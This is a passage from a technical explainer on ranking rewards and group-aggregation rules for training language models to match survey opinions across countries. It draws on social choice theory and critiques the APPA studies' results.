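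The designer still has to choose a suitable distance. The Wasserstein distance measures how much of the total must move between answers, and how far, to turn one set of shares into the other. That makes sense for a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". On the Germany question, however, it would treat a shift from "too much" to "DK/Refused" as three times as serious as an equal shift from "too much" to "too little", only because of the order of the options. *APPA* therefore uses the Jensen–Shannon reward for training on GlobalOpinionQA and the Wasserstein reward for OpinionQA.

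A model can also earn a high reward for closeness to the shares without predicting their order. In the running example, assigning 0.25 to every answer would earn a Jensen–Shannon reward of about 0.91 (with base-2 logarithms). A random ranking averages only 0.25 under the position-match Borda reward, so scores of 0.9 for shares and 0.5 for rankings wouldn't show that the model predicts shares better than rankings.

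Writing shares is also harder for a small model than writing letters, because the numbers have to add up to 1. After training on GlobalOpinionQA, format scores in *APPA* ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 for shares and from 0.97 to 1 for rankings.

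## Several groups and one model

In the ranking studies, each group is a country. The server sends the model's ranking to every group, and each group compares it with its own target and returns a reward. The server then combines these rewards into the one number that PPO uses. Because the prompt asks about "a typical group" and names no country, the model has to write one ranking for all of them. Which ranking counts as typical depends on the type of reward and on how the server combines the groups' rewards.

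When targets differ, no single ranking can earn full marks from every group. In Pew's 2017 results on Germany's influence, "too much" (A) came first and "about right" (C) second in both the United Kingdom and Hungary. More Britons gave no answer (D) than said "too little" (B), but more Hungarians said "too little" than gave no answer, so the targets are A,C,D,B and A,C,B,D. Any single ranking can average at most 0.5 across the two under exact match, 0.85 under the position-match Borda reward and 0.83 under Kendall's measure. A low average score may therefore reflect disagreement between the groups rather than a poor model of their preferences. Neither ranking study reports the highest score its groups' targets would allow.

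Naming the country in the prompt would remove this ceiling, because the model could then give each country its own ranking. In the studies, the model has to give a single compromise ranking, and the highest-scoring compromise depends on which of the three rewards is used.

### Averaging nine groups

The simplest rule takes the mean of the groups' rewards. Each country counts once, so Argentina has as much influence as India.

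Suppose there are nine groups and three answers. Four groups rank the answers A,B,C, three rank them B,C,A and two rank them C,B,A. The table gives the average reward for each ranking the model could write. (The example is invented and its figures are exact calculations, not results from a study.)

| Model's ranking | Groups with this target | Exact match | Position-match Borda | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
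| A,B,C | 4 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| A,C,B | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.26 |
| B,A,C | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| B,C,A | 3 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| C,A,B | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| C,B,A | 2 | 0.22 | 0.43 | −0.11 |

A,B,C scores highest under both exact match and the position-match reward, while B,C,A scores highest under Kendall's measure. The Borda voting rule gives B 12 points, A 8 and C 7, so its ranking is B,A,C. That ranking comes fifth out of six under the position-match reward.

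Average exact match always selects the most common target. Voting theorists call this modal ranking, and *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) notes that it is a plurality vote in which the candidates are whole rankings. Like any plurality vote, it can select an unrepresentative option when similar options split the vote. Suppose four groups have the nearly identical targets A,B,C,D, A,B,D,C, A,C,B,D and B,A,C,D, and two groups have D,C,B,A. Exact match selects D,C,B,A because it is the only target that two groups share. Under Kendall's measure, D,C,B,A averages −0.17 and A,B,C,D averages 0.17.

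### Kendall's measure and the Kemeny rule

Average τ falls in proportion to the average number of pairs in the wrong order, so the ranking with the highest average τ disagrees with the groups on the fewest pairs in total. Choosing that ranking is known as the Kemeny rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959.

In the example, five of the nine groups put B above A, seven put B above C and five put C above A. The ranking B,C,A follows the majority on all three pairs, so no other ranking can do better. B is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other answer head to head. The Kemeny rule always puts a Condorcet winner first.

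A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. If one group ranks A,B,C, another B,C,A and a third C,A,B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two groups to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle of this kind exists whenever there is no Condorcet winner. For these three groups, average τ is 0.11 for each group's own ranking and −0.11 for the other three rankings, so this reward doesn't favor any group over another. The position-match reward provides no training signal, because each answer appears once in each place and all six rankings therefore score 0.33.

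Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) explain in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* that if more than half of the groups share a ranking, the Kemeny rule selects it and the other groups have no influence. If 60% of countries had the target A,B,C,D and 40% had D,C,B,A, a model trained on average τ would score highest by always writing A,B,C,D. The majority's ranking may be what "typical" should mean, but ignoring the other 40% is an odd result for a method meant to serve many groups.

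Lederer and his co-authors revive an alternative that Kemeny proposed in the same work, which squares each group's number of wrong pairs before averaging. Large disagreements then count disproportionately more. With the 60–40 split, this rule chooses a ranking that agrees with the majority on four of the six pairs and with the minority on the other two. In the nine-group example it selects B,A,C, as the Borda count does. A training program could use this rule by setting each group's reward to minus the square of its number of wrong pairs, though neither ranking study tried this.

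### Why the position-match reward chooses differently

Aubin, Rolland and colleagues (2026), in *Deepest voting on rankings*, describe voting rules as ways of finding the ranking at the center of all the votes. The center depends on the distance used. The Kemeny rule counts the pairs of answers that two rankings order differently. The position-match reward corresponds to a weighted Hamming distance, which adds a penalty for each answer that two rankings put in different places.

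This distance scores each place almost independently. Six of the nine groups have B second, so the position-match reward favors rankings with B second, even though B beats both rivals head to head. The two highest-scoring rankings, A,B,C and C,B,A, are exact opposites. The winner, A,B,C, puts A first even though A loses to both B and C by five groups to four. An answer that loses every head-to-head comparison can never come first under the Kemeny rule or the Borda count.

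The position-match reward can also lower an option in the selected ranking when a group moves that option up. For example, if three groups have the targets A,B,C, B,A,C and C,B,A, the reward selects A,B,C, with an average of 0.50. If the third group then moves A from last place to second, making its target C,A,B, and the other two groups don't change, the selected ranking becomes B,A,C. A loses first place because the third group no longer has B second, which had counted in favor of A,B,C. With average τ, the same change moves A up, and the selected ranking goes from B,A,C to A,B,C.

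The position-match reward can still be useful as a measure of agreement with one group, but a program that needs the Borda count's ranking should average Spearman's correlation instead. That correlation depends on multiplying each answer's Borda points in one ranking by its points in the other and adding the products, so summing it over groups is equivalent to first adding up each answer's points across the groups. In the nine-group example, the correlation averages 0.28 for B,A,C and 0.22 for B,C,A.

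Disagreement also weakens the training signal. If all nine groups had the same target, the average Kendall reward would have a standard deviation of 0.64 across the six rankings. With the split above, it is 0.19. PPO with whitening across a batch would therefore make updates on this question about 30% as large as on a question where all the groups agree. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, so a narrow preference for one compromise ranking would have as much effect as a unanimous preference.

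### The minimum and the maximum

Averaging rewards across groups can leave some groups poorly served on most questions. The minimum rule is meant to prevent this by using only the lowest reward that any group gives.

It fails when combined with exact match, because when two groups have different targets, every output is wrong for at least one of them and gets a reward of 0. The British and Hungarian targets differ only in the order of two unpopular answers, yet those two countries alone would stop the model from learning anything about ranking from the Germany question.

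Kendall's measure still provides a signal in this case. Either country's ranking has a minimum τ of 0.67, and a ranking that put "about right" first would score less. For the nine groups, the minimum τ is −0.33 for B,A,C; B,C,A; and C,A,B. It is −1 for the other three rankings, each of which completely reverses some group's target. The signal is crude, because it scores C,A,B the same as the Kemeny ranking, although no group holds C,A,B and its average τ is the second lowest. The signal disappears if every possible ranking is some group's target, because every output then completely reverses one of the targets. With only two answers, this happens if a single group dissents.

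With the position-match reward, the minimum is 0 for every ranking except C,B,A, which earns 0.17. C,B,A wins even though it is the smallest faction's target and the exact reverse of the largest faction's, because it has B second, which matches the first four groups, and A last, which matches the next three. The minimum rule does not depend on how many groups hold each view, so the result would be the same if 400 groups ranked the answers A,B,C. The rule is also vulnerable to errors in the predicted shares, since one group's mistaken target can determine the reward.

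Another mismatch between this rule and its purpose is that it takes the minimum separately for each output, whereas the studies judge the worst-served group by its average over all test questions. Suppose two groups answer two questions. One model earns rewards of 1 and 0 from the first group and 0 and 1 from the second. Another model earns 0.3 from both groups on both questions. The first model serves each group better, with an average of 0.5 against 0.3, but under the minimum rule it scores 0 on both questions and the second model scores 0.3.

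The maximum rule uses the highest reward from any group, so matching one group is enough. In the example, the rankings A,B,C; B,C,A; and C,B,A all earn 1 under all three rewards. Training therefore favors none of them, and the model will probably settle on whichever it already writes most often. The rule makes the exact-match reward less sparse, since a random guess succeeds half the time instead of one time in six. But the extra successes come from accepting the two-group minority's ranking as fully correct.

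### Adaptive alpha aggregation

The average, minimum and maximum are special cases of a formula by Park and colleagues (2024), which Srewa and colleagues take as their starting point in *APPA*. For N groups with rewards r₁ to r_N, the combined reward is

R = (1/α) · log[(exp(α·r₁) + … + exp(α·r_N))/N].

The number α determines how the rule combines unequal rewards. As α approaches 0, R approaches the average. R is close to the maximum when α is large and positive, and close to the minimum when α is large and negative. If two groups give rewards of 1 and 0, R is 0.62 when α is 1, 0.38 when α is −1 and 0.07 when α is −10.

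Both ranking studies replace this single number with a separate weight α_g for each group, which changes during training:

R = log[(exp(α₁·r₁) + … + exp(α_N·r_N))/N],

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/T) / [exp((1 − h₁)/T) + … + exp((1 − h_N)/T)].

Here h_g records how well the model has served group g so far, and T is a setting that the studies fix at 0.1. In *APPA*, the record is 80% the previous value and 20% the group's average reward in the latest batch. A group with a poor record gets a larger weight, and as its rewards improve, some of that weight shifts to other groups. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the program uses a plain average.

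The weights add up to 1, so with many groups most of the weights are small. For small weights, the formula is close to the weighted sum α₁·r₁ + … + α_N·r_N, divided by N, so the adaptive rule works roughly like a weighted average. But the exponential gives slightly more influence to groups that are already pleased with the output, and Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the neediest group isn't guaranteed the most influence on every output.

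A group's weight depends on how well the model has served it over all questions, not on how well an output suits it on the current one. A country that the model usually serves badly gets extra influence even on a question where it agrees with everyone else, and a country that the model usually serves well gets little help on the one question where it disagrees with all the others.

The weights also depend on the range of the reward. At T = 0.1, two groups whose records differ by 0.1 have weights in the ratio e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7 to 1. In the comparison study, Srewa and colleagues leave the Kendall reward on its scale from −1 to 1. A gap of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.2 on that scale, which raises the ratio to about 7.4 to 1. Doubling the range squares the ratio, as halving T would. Whitening can't undo this, because the program whitens the rewards after combining them across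 groups.

The difference can change the selected ranking. Suppose the model has served the two C,B,A groups slightly worse than the other seven, by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the program first converts τ to that scale, the two groups hold 44% of the total weight, and the adaptive rule still selects B,C,A. If it uses τ unconverted, they hold 68%, and the rule selects C,B,A. Comparing unconverted Kendall rewards with Borda rewards at the same T therefore also compares two strengths of reweighting. *APPA* avoids this problem by scaling all its rewards from 0 to 1.

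### Learning one reward from pooled comparisons

In the ranking studies, each group's reward stays separate until the server combines it with the others. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers combine people's views earlier, by training a single reward model on the annotators' pooled choices without recording who made them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such a reward model ranks replies in the order of their Borda counts. The model, called Bradley–Terry, predicts the share of people who prefer one reply to another by applying the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to the difference between the replies' scores. Training fits the scores to the data, and at the best fit, each reply's average predicted win rate against the others equals its average observed win rate. A reply with a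 higher score always has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores put the replies in the same order as the observed win rates, which is the Borda order.

The proof assumes idealized conditions, in which there is enough data to reveal the true share of people who prefer each reply in every pair, and developers choose the pairs uniformly at random. It also assumes that the model can give each reply any score, without the constraints of a real neural network. A standard penalty on large scores doesn't change the result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* shows that a similar result holds when developers choose some replies for comparison more often than others, but the win rates then give more weight to the rivals that appear more often.

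If the nine groups were nine annotators, the reward model would rank the answers B, A, C. Only 44% of the annotators prefer A to C, but the fitted model would predict about 54%, because one score per answer cannot reproduce all three head-to-head results.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a starker example. Two people rank red over green over blue, while three rank blue over red over green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although a majority ranks blue first. Without green, which nobody prefers to red, blue would beat red three to two. The blue supporters could also win by falsely ranking red last, which would cut red's score to 4. Siththaranjan and his co-authors warn that annotators have this incentive in RLHF too.

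The Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. In another of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The minority may lose the means to pay for college so that the majority can have a little more convenience. No method could reliably correct this from the comparisons alone, because mild and strong preferences produce the same choices. Rankings don't record the strength of preferences either.

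In a small simulation, the learned scores also closely followed the Borda count, as the theory predicts. Most options had a fixed value, but the best ones were worth either a great deal or nothing, depending on a factor hidden from the model. By the Borda formula, an option worth 0.9 on average would rank equal to an option with a fixed value of 0.4.

### Replies from social choice theory

Some researchers think the Borda result helps explain why chatbots are bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the training formula, and not only developers' safety tuning, can make models feel like "the safe average". But the result applies to an idealized reward model, and later work shows that practical details can change the voting rule.

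One such detail is whether developers keep the split among annotators. Many record only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the rest as noise. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In the nine-group example, B wins two contests, C one and A none, which gives the ranking B,C,A. This small change in data processing therefore moves the reward model from the Borda ranking to the ranking with the highest average τ. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF does respect majorities and Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

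Real reward models also have fewer degrees of freedom than the theorem assumes. They compute scores from features of the text, so changing one reply's score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies models whose score is a weighted sum of such features. These models can rank one reply above another even when every annotator prefers the second, which a Borda count never does. This happens because training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous pair wrong. The paper proves that such cases exist but does not show that they are common.

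Near-duplicate replies cause another problem, because a language model often produces many versions of the same answer. In the color example, green helped red win by giving it an extra rival to beat. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the same survey describes, reduce this effect by giving less weight to replies that closely resemble others. Survey questions have fixed lists of answers, but their designers still decide whether to offer one version of an opinion or two.

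Other proposals avoid forcing disagreement into one score. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to produce replies that people prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. If the preferences form a cycle, the trained model varies its replies instead of always giving the same one. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a method that learns a collection of reward functions. If 60% of annotators prefer one reply to another, about 60% of the reward functions should score that reply higher.

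The ranking studies have an advantage here because they have each group's whole ranking. Pooled comparisons are enough to calculate the Kemeny ranking, the Copeland ranking and the Borda count, which depend only on how many people prefer each option in each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in an appendix that, among voting rules that give points for each place in a ranking, the Borda count is essentially the only one that can be calculated from pooled comparisons.

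Pooled pairwise comparisons cannot reproduce the choices of exact match or the position-match reward. Suppose two groups have the targets B,A,C and C,A,B. The groups then split one to one on every pair of answers. They also split one to one on every pair if their targets are A,B,C and C,B,A, so the pooled comparisons are identical in the two cases. Average τ is 0 for every ranking in both. But exact match and the position-match reward favor the groups' own rankings, which have A in the middle in the first case and B in the middle in the second. A developer who wanted the rankings favored by either reward would have to collect complete rankings from each group.

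## The experiments that compare the three rewards

The comparison study appears to be the only published experiment that trains one model with each of the three rewards on the same ranking task. Srewa and colleagues released it in December 2025, and a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted it. Their April 2026 follow-up, *APPA*, covers more models and a second dataset but trains its ranking models only with the position-match Borda reward.

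### Twelve ranking models

Srewa and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, one pass of supervised training on survey preferences averaged over the population. They then ran PPO on the resulting model twelve times, once for each combination of the three rewards with four aggregation rules (average, minimum, maximum and adaptive). They used 2,554 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and held out a fifth, about 511, for testing.

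They scored every model on all three measures, whichever reward it was trained on. A model should do well on the measure it was trained to maximize, so the other two show whether it learned anything more general. A country's alignment score is its average over the test questions. The table gives the mean of these scores across countries for three of the rules.

| Training reward | Aggregation rule | Kendall score | Borda score | Exact-match score |
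|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | none | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Kendall | adaptive | 0.58 | 0.47 | at least 0.31 |
| Borda | adaptive | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Exact match | adaptive | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Kendall | average | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Borda | average | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Exact match | average | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Kendall | minimum | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Borda | minimum | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
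| Exact match | minimum | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

(The "at least" comes from the worst-served country's score of 0.31, since a mean can't be lower than its lowest value.)

Borda training produced more perfect rankings than exact-match training, by 0.39 to 0.35 under both the adaptive rule and the average. Partial credit could explain this if exact match left too many prompts without a correct output to learn from. But exact-match training led by 0.34 to 0.30 under the minimum rule, so Borda's advantage may depend on how the server combines the groups' rewards.

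The published averages also give a rough idea of how good the wrong rankings were. A perfect ranking scores 1 on both the Borda and exact-match measures, so the difference between the two average scores is the Borda credit from imperfect rankings. For the supervised model, this is 0.50 − 0.31 = 0.19. Since 69% of its rankings were wrong, each earned about 0.28 on average. Under the adaptive rule, this average was also about 0.28 after exact-match training, but 0.36 after Borda training. Exact-match training therefore made more rankings perfect without putting more answers in place in the others. It did improve the pairwise order of the others, raising their Kendall score from about 0.10 to 0.22, even though the exact-match reward is the same for every wrong ranking.

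Starting from the supervised model, Kendall training under the adaptive rule raised the share of pairs in the right order from 69% to 79%, the best result on that measure, but lowered the Borda score from 0.50 to 0.47. The Borda score also fell under the average and the minimum. A plausible explanation is that the models wrote rankings like B,A,D,C for the target A,B,C,D, which lose Borda credit, but the study doesn't include example outputs to check this.

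The Kendall reward's lead on the Kendall score also depends heavily on the aggregation rule. With plain averaging, the three rewards score nearly the same, at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49. Switching to the adaptive rule adds 0.08 for Kendall training, 0.04 for Borda training and nothing for exact-match training. Part of this difference could come from the Kendall reward's wider range, which strengthens the adaptive rule's reweighting. A run with the Kendall reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1 would have shown whether it does.

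### The worst-served country

The adaptive and minimum rules are meant to help the groups the model serves badly. Each cell in the next table gives the mean Borda score over countries, followed by the score of the worst-served country. The supervised baseline has a mean of 0.50 and a worst-country score of 0.41.

| Training reward | Adaptive | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.47, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.40 | 0.46, 0.41 | 0.53, 0.44 |
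| Borda | 0.61, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.54, 0.45 |
| Exact match | 0.53, 0.42 | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.44 |

With Borda training, the adaptive rule gave the highest mean, but the plain average gave a slightly higher score for the worst-off country. The minimum rule had the lowest worst-country score for two of the three rewards. The maximum rule does nothing to protect the worst-off country, yet its worst-country score was at least as high as the adaptive rule's for all three rewards. All twelve worst-country scores lie between 0.40 and 0.47, so it's hard to see much effect of the aggregation rule.

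Srewa and colleagues reach a different conclusion in the discussion of their fairness plot, but it seems to rest on a labeling mistake. They write that with Borda training the adaptive rule achieves the highest worst-group scores, which they give as 0.53 on the Kendall measure, 0.61 on the Borda measure and 0.39 on exact match. In their results table, however, 0.61 is the mean, and the worst country's score is 0.45. The 0.39 must be a mean too, because the best worst-country score marked in that column is 0.31. In their recommendation later in the same section, they describe the range from 0.53 to 0.61 as an average. The figures for exact-match training have the same problem, but those for Kendall training are worst-group scores. A reader who used that passage to compare the rewards on the Borda measure would therefore compare the worst-group score of 0.42 for Kendall training with the mean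 of 0.61 for Borda training, instead of with its worst-group score of 0.45.

### What the fairness index adds

The study also reports the fairness index, 1/(1 + CoV²), averaged over questions. The index is high when the groups' rewards vary little relative to their mean. With the adaptive rule, Borda training raised the index from 0.87 to 0.95 on the Borda measure, the highest of the twelve runs, while Kendall training lowered it to 0.81.

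Under exact match, the index has a simple meaning. Suppose a share p of the countries match the model's ranking. The mean reward is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so CoV² is (1 − p)/p and the index is

1/(1 + (1 − p)/p) = p.

The supervised model has an average index of 0.83 but an average exact-match score of 0.31, so the index column adds information. A ranking that matches 70% of the countries has an index of 0.7. If the index equaled the share of countries matched on every question, the two averages would be the same.

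The likely explanation is the treatment of questions on which no country matched. The standard deviation and the mean are both zero on these questions, so the formula is undefined. *APPA* sets the index to 1 whenever all groups receive identical rewards, because it considers them perfectly fair. A ranking that is wrong for every country therefore counts as much towards fairness as one that is right for every country, and a model that never matched any country would have a perfect index.

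If the comparison study used the same rule, the index minus the exact-match score gives the share of questions on which the model's ranking matched no country's. This share is 52% for the supervised model (0.83 − 0.31) and 47% for Borda training with the adaptive rule, whose index is 0.86. If the program dropped those questions instead, the shares would be about 63% and 55%. Either way, even the best model for exact match failed to match any country on about half of the questions. Disagreement between countries can't explain these failures, because the model could have matched at least one country on any question by writing that country's ranking.

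Kendall training with the minimum rule is the most extreme case. Its exact-match index is 0.99, although its average score is 0.30 and the worst-served country's score is 0.28. By the same reasoning, the model matched no country on about 69% of the questions and nearly every country on the rest, so the result is fair only in that the model failed all countries on the same questions.

It also suggests that the countries' targets were identical or nearly identical on roughly 30% of the questions. This would explain why exact match could learn anything under the minimum rule, which needs every country to have the same target. That seems like a lot of agreement for real surveys, given results like those on Germany's influence. Questions with only two answers would account for some of it. The network that predicts each country's shares may also smooth out differences between countries. If so,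 the experiments test the rewards on milder conflicts than the surveys contain. Srewa and colleagues warn that the dataset "may be relatively conducive to cross-group alignment".

### Writing shares instead of rankings

In the companion task, the model writes the share of people who choose each answer. Srewa and colleagues trained it with six rewards and four aggregation rules, which made 24 more runs. Three of the rewards depend on how close the shares are to the target: the Wasserstein distance, the KL divergence and cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. The other three are the ranking rewards, applied to the order of the shares. The table shows some of the results with plain averaging. Higher scores are better for every measure except the Wasserstein distance.

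| Training reward | Wasserstein distance | Cosine similarity | Kendall score | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Cosine | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| KL | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Borda | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Exact match | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Each kind of reward mostly improved what it measures. Training on the order of the shares raised the ranking scores but made the shares less accurate, by cosine similarity, than they were before PPO. This isn't surprising, because ranking rewards ignore the margins between answers. The cosine reward halved the Wasserstein distance but didn't improve the order. The paper's statement that distance-based rewards "substantially outperform" ranking-based ones is therefore true of the accuracy of the shares, but not of these two ranking measures.

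The KL reward was the best compromise in this table, because it came close to the ranking rewards on pairwise order and kept the shares accurate. It beat the ranking rewards on the position-match Borda measure, scoring 0.48 compared with 0.38 for exact-match training and for one of the models trained on the Borda reward. The supervised baseline also scored 0.38. The KL reward may be easier to learn from because it changes with every adjustment to the shares, while a ranking reward changes only when two shares switch places.

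Having the model write letters still worked better for a user who only wants the ranking. Borda training with plain averaging scored 0.39 on exact match in the ranking task and 0.29 here, and its Kendall scores were 0.49 and 0.42, respectively. The supervised starting points also differed, so the output format isn't the only possible cause.

Srewa and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein or cosine reward with the adaptive rule for this task. The adaptive part of that advice has little support, because the rule was probably never active in the runs with those two rewards. It switches to a plain average when the fairness index is at least 0.9, and the supervised model already had an index of 0.98 for Wasserstein and 0.97 for cosine. The results look the same under both rules. With the cosine reward, for example, each gives an average Kendall score of 0.28 and a worst-country score of 0.19.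 With KL, the index started at 0.88, below the threshold, and the two rules produced different models. The worst-country Kendall score was 0.18 with the adaptive rule and 0.29 with the average.

The index is high for shares partly because it depends on where a score's zero point is. Suppose two countries are at Wasserstein distances of 0.05 and 0.15 from the model's answer, which gives an index of 0.80. Subtracting each distance from 1 gives similarities of 0.95 and 0.85, which contain the same information but have an index of 0.997. An index of 0.99 for shares and 0.92 for rankings therefore doesn't show that the countries were treated more equally in the shares task.

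### The follow-up with three models

*APPA* raised the threshold to 0.99 so that the adaptive rule would stay active for most of training. It also scaled every reward to between 0 and 1, added the format score and dropped the maximum rule. It trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B as well as Gemma-2-2B. The second dataset was OpinionQA, which covers US demographic groups.

The Borda score is also the only ranking measure reported, so the study can't show whether the other two rewards would have done better, or whether Borda training improved pairwise order. It shows how reliably a model can learn from the Borda reward. Each cell below gives the mean score across groups, then the score of the worst-served group.

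| Dataset and model | Untrained | Supervised | Minimum | Average | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma | 0.461, 0.434 | 0.339, 0.329 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama | 0.363, 0.351 | 0.461, 0.450 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen | 0.326, 0.277 | 0.360, 0.351 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.442, 0.429 |
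| OpinionQA, Gemma | 0.383, 0.255 | 0.471, 0.318 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.503, 0.315 |
| OpinionQA, Llama | 0.364, 0.231 | 0.402, 0.253 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.499, 0.285 |
| OpinionQA, Qwen | 0.334, 0.218 | 0.366, 0.239 | 0.428, 0.237 | 0.424, 0.210 | 0.450, 0.230 |

With the adaptive rule, the mean score rose in all six rows, by 0.03 to 0.10 over the better of the untrained and supervised models. Averaging also improved every row, though the gain for Gemma on GlobalOpinionQA was only 0.008. These consistent gains suggest that small models learn something about group rankings from the Borda reward. For Llama on GlobalOpinionQA, some of the rise from 0.363 came from better formatting, because the untrained model often gave incomplete or repeated letters.

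On GlobalOpinionQA, supervised training lowered Gemma's score from 0.461 to 0.339, which Srewa and colleagues attribute to using only the majority's answer as the label. PPO with the adaptive rule then raised the score by 0.172, but more than two thirds of that gain only made up for the earlier drop. The comparison study reports no scores for its models before supervised training, so its improvements over the supervised baseline could include some similar recovery.

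*APPA*'s headline claim, that the adaptive rule improves worst-group alignment by up to 28% over averaging, comes from the same row. The adaptive rule scored 0.461 and averaging scored 0.359. Averaging did unusually badly there, since the worst-served country scored 0.434 with the untrained model. The adaptive rule's gain over the untrained model is 6%.

On GlobalOpinionQA, the adaptive rule had the best worst-group score for all three models. This supports the rule more strongly than the comparison study did. On OpinionQA, however, Gemma and Qwen had slightly better worst-group scores after supervised training than after PPO with any of the three rules. For Llama, the minimum rule did best.

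### Scores and chance

These Borda scores are less impressive given that random rankings average 1/K. If every question had four answers, Gemma's rise from 0.461 to 0.511 on GlobalOpinionQA would move it from 28% to 35% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

But the number of answers varies, and *APPA* doesn't report how many questions have two, three or more. If equal numbers of questions had two, three, four and five answers, the chance score would be 0.32, almost exactly what the untrained Qwen model scored on GlobalOpinionQA. Scoring random rankings on the actual test questions would take almost no compute and would make all the scores easier to interpret.

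The shares task also needs a simple baseline. In that task, training with the adaptive rule raised Gemma's average Jensen–Shannon score on GlobalOpinionQA from 0.682 to 0.861. A model that always assigned equal shares would score about 0.87 on the British answers to the question about Germany's influence and 0.80 on the Spanish ones (with base-2 logarithms). Two results for a single question can't estimate the average for the dataset, but they show that a score in the 0.80s doesn't require much knowledge of a country.

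### How strong is the case for Borda?

For ranking tasks, Srewa and colleagues recommend the Borda reward with the adaptive rule. They say that Borda training performs best overall and cite its average of 0.61, the study's highest score for ranking. But that is a Borda score, while Kendall training's best result, 0.58, is a Kendall score, and the two measures have different chance levels. With four answers, 0.61 is 48% of the way from chance to a perfect Borda score, while 0.58 is 58% of the way from chance, which is 0, to a perfect Kendall score. Each reward also has an advantage on its own measure, so scores on that measure can't show which reward is best.

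The scores on the other measures are better evidence for Borda training. Under the adaptive rule, it beat both the supervised baseline and exact-match training on all three measures. It scored 0.05 below Kendall training on the Kendall measure and 0.14 above it on the Borda measure. On this evidence, someone who had to choose one of the three rewards without knowing exactly how a ranking would be used could reasonably pick Borda.

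The study reports no repeated runs or error bars, which makes it hard to judge how much confidence that choice deserves. The sampling of test questions alone adds noticeable error. Because countries often match or fail together, an exact-match score of about 0.37 is roughly as precise as a result from 511 yes-or-no trials, which gives a standard error of 0.02. The difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 0.03 if the models had answered separate sets of questions. They answered the same questions, which should reduce the error somewhat, but Borda's lead of 0.04 on exact match could still be partly or wholly due to chance. Its lead of 0.08 over exact-match training on the Borda measure is harder to explain by the choice of questions.

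Repeating PPO with a different random seed can also change a model's scores, but the size of this effect is unknown here. The closest thing to a repeat is Gemma, which was trained with the Borda reward on the same dataset in both studies. With the adaptive rule, its mean Borda score was 0.61 in the comparison study and 0.511 in *APPA*. With averaging, the scores were 0.58 and 0.469. The setups differed in several ways, including the supervised labels, the format score and the number of trainable parameters, so these drops don't measure random variation. But at about 0.10, they are larger than the gap between Borda and exact-match training in either version of the comparison, and the setup differences might affect the three rewards differently.

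Another weakness is that the same predictor supplies both the training and test targets. If it systematically puts two answers in the wrong order for a country, a model that learns this mistake scores higher. Neither study reports scores against the actual survey results, although GlobalOpinionQA contains them for many of the country-question pairs. Testing the trained models on those pairs would show how much of the improvement is real, and whether some rewards make a model copy the predictor's errors more than others.

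The comparison study used only Gemma-2-2B, which is very small by current standards. The exact-match reward works worst when correct rankings are rare, so a larger model that got more rankings right from the start might lose less by training on it. No independent group appears to have repeated the study with this model or a larger one.

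## Rewards that weight the top and still credit near misses

The position-match Borda reward puts the most weight on the top of the list but gives no credit to an answer that is one place off. Kendall's measure credits near misses but penalizes a swap at the top no more than one at the bottom. Search-engine researchers have long used measures that both weight the top and credit near misses, because people look mainly at the first few results but still benefit from a useful page in second place. Several research groups now use these measures as rewards for language models that rank documents.

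### Four measures from search and statistics

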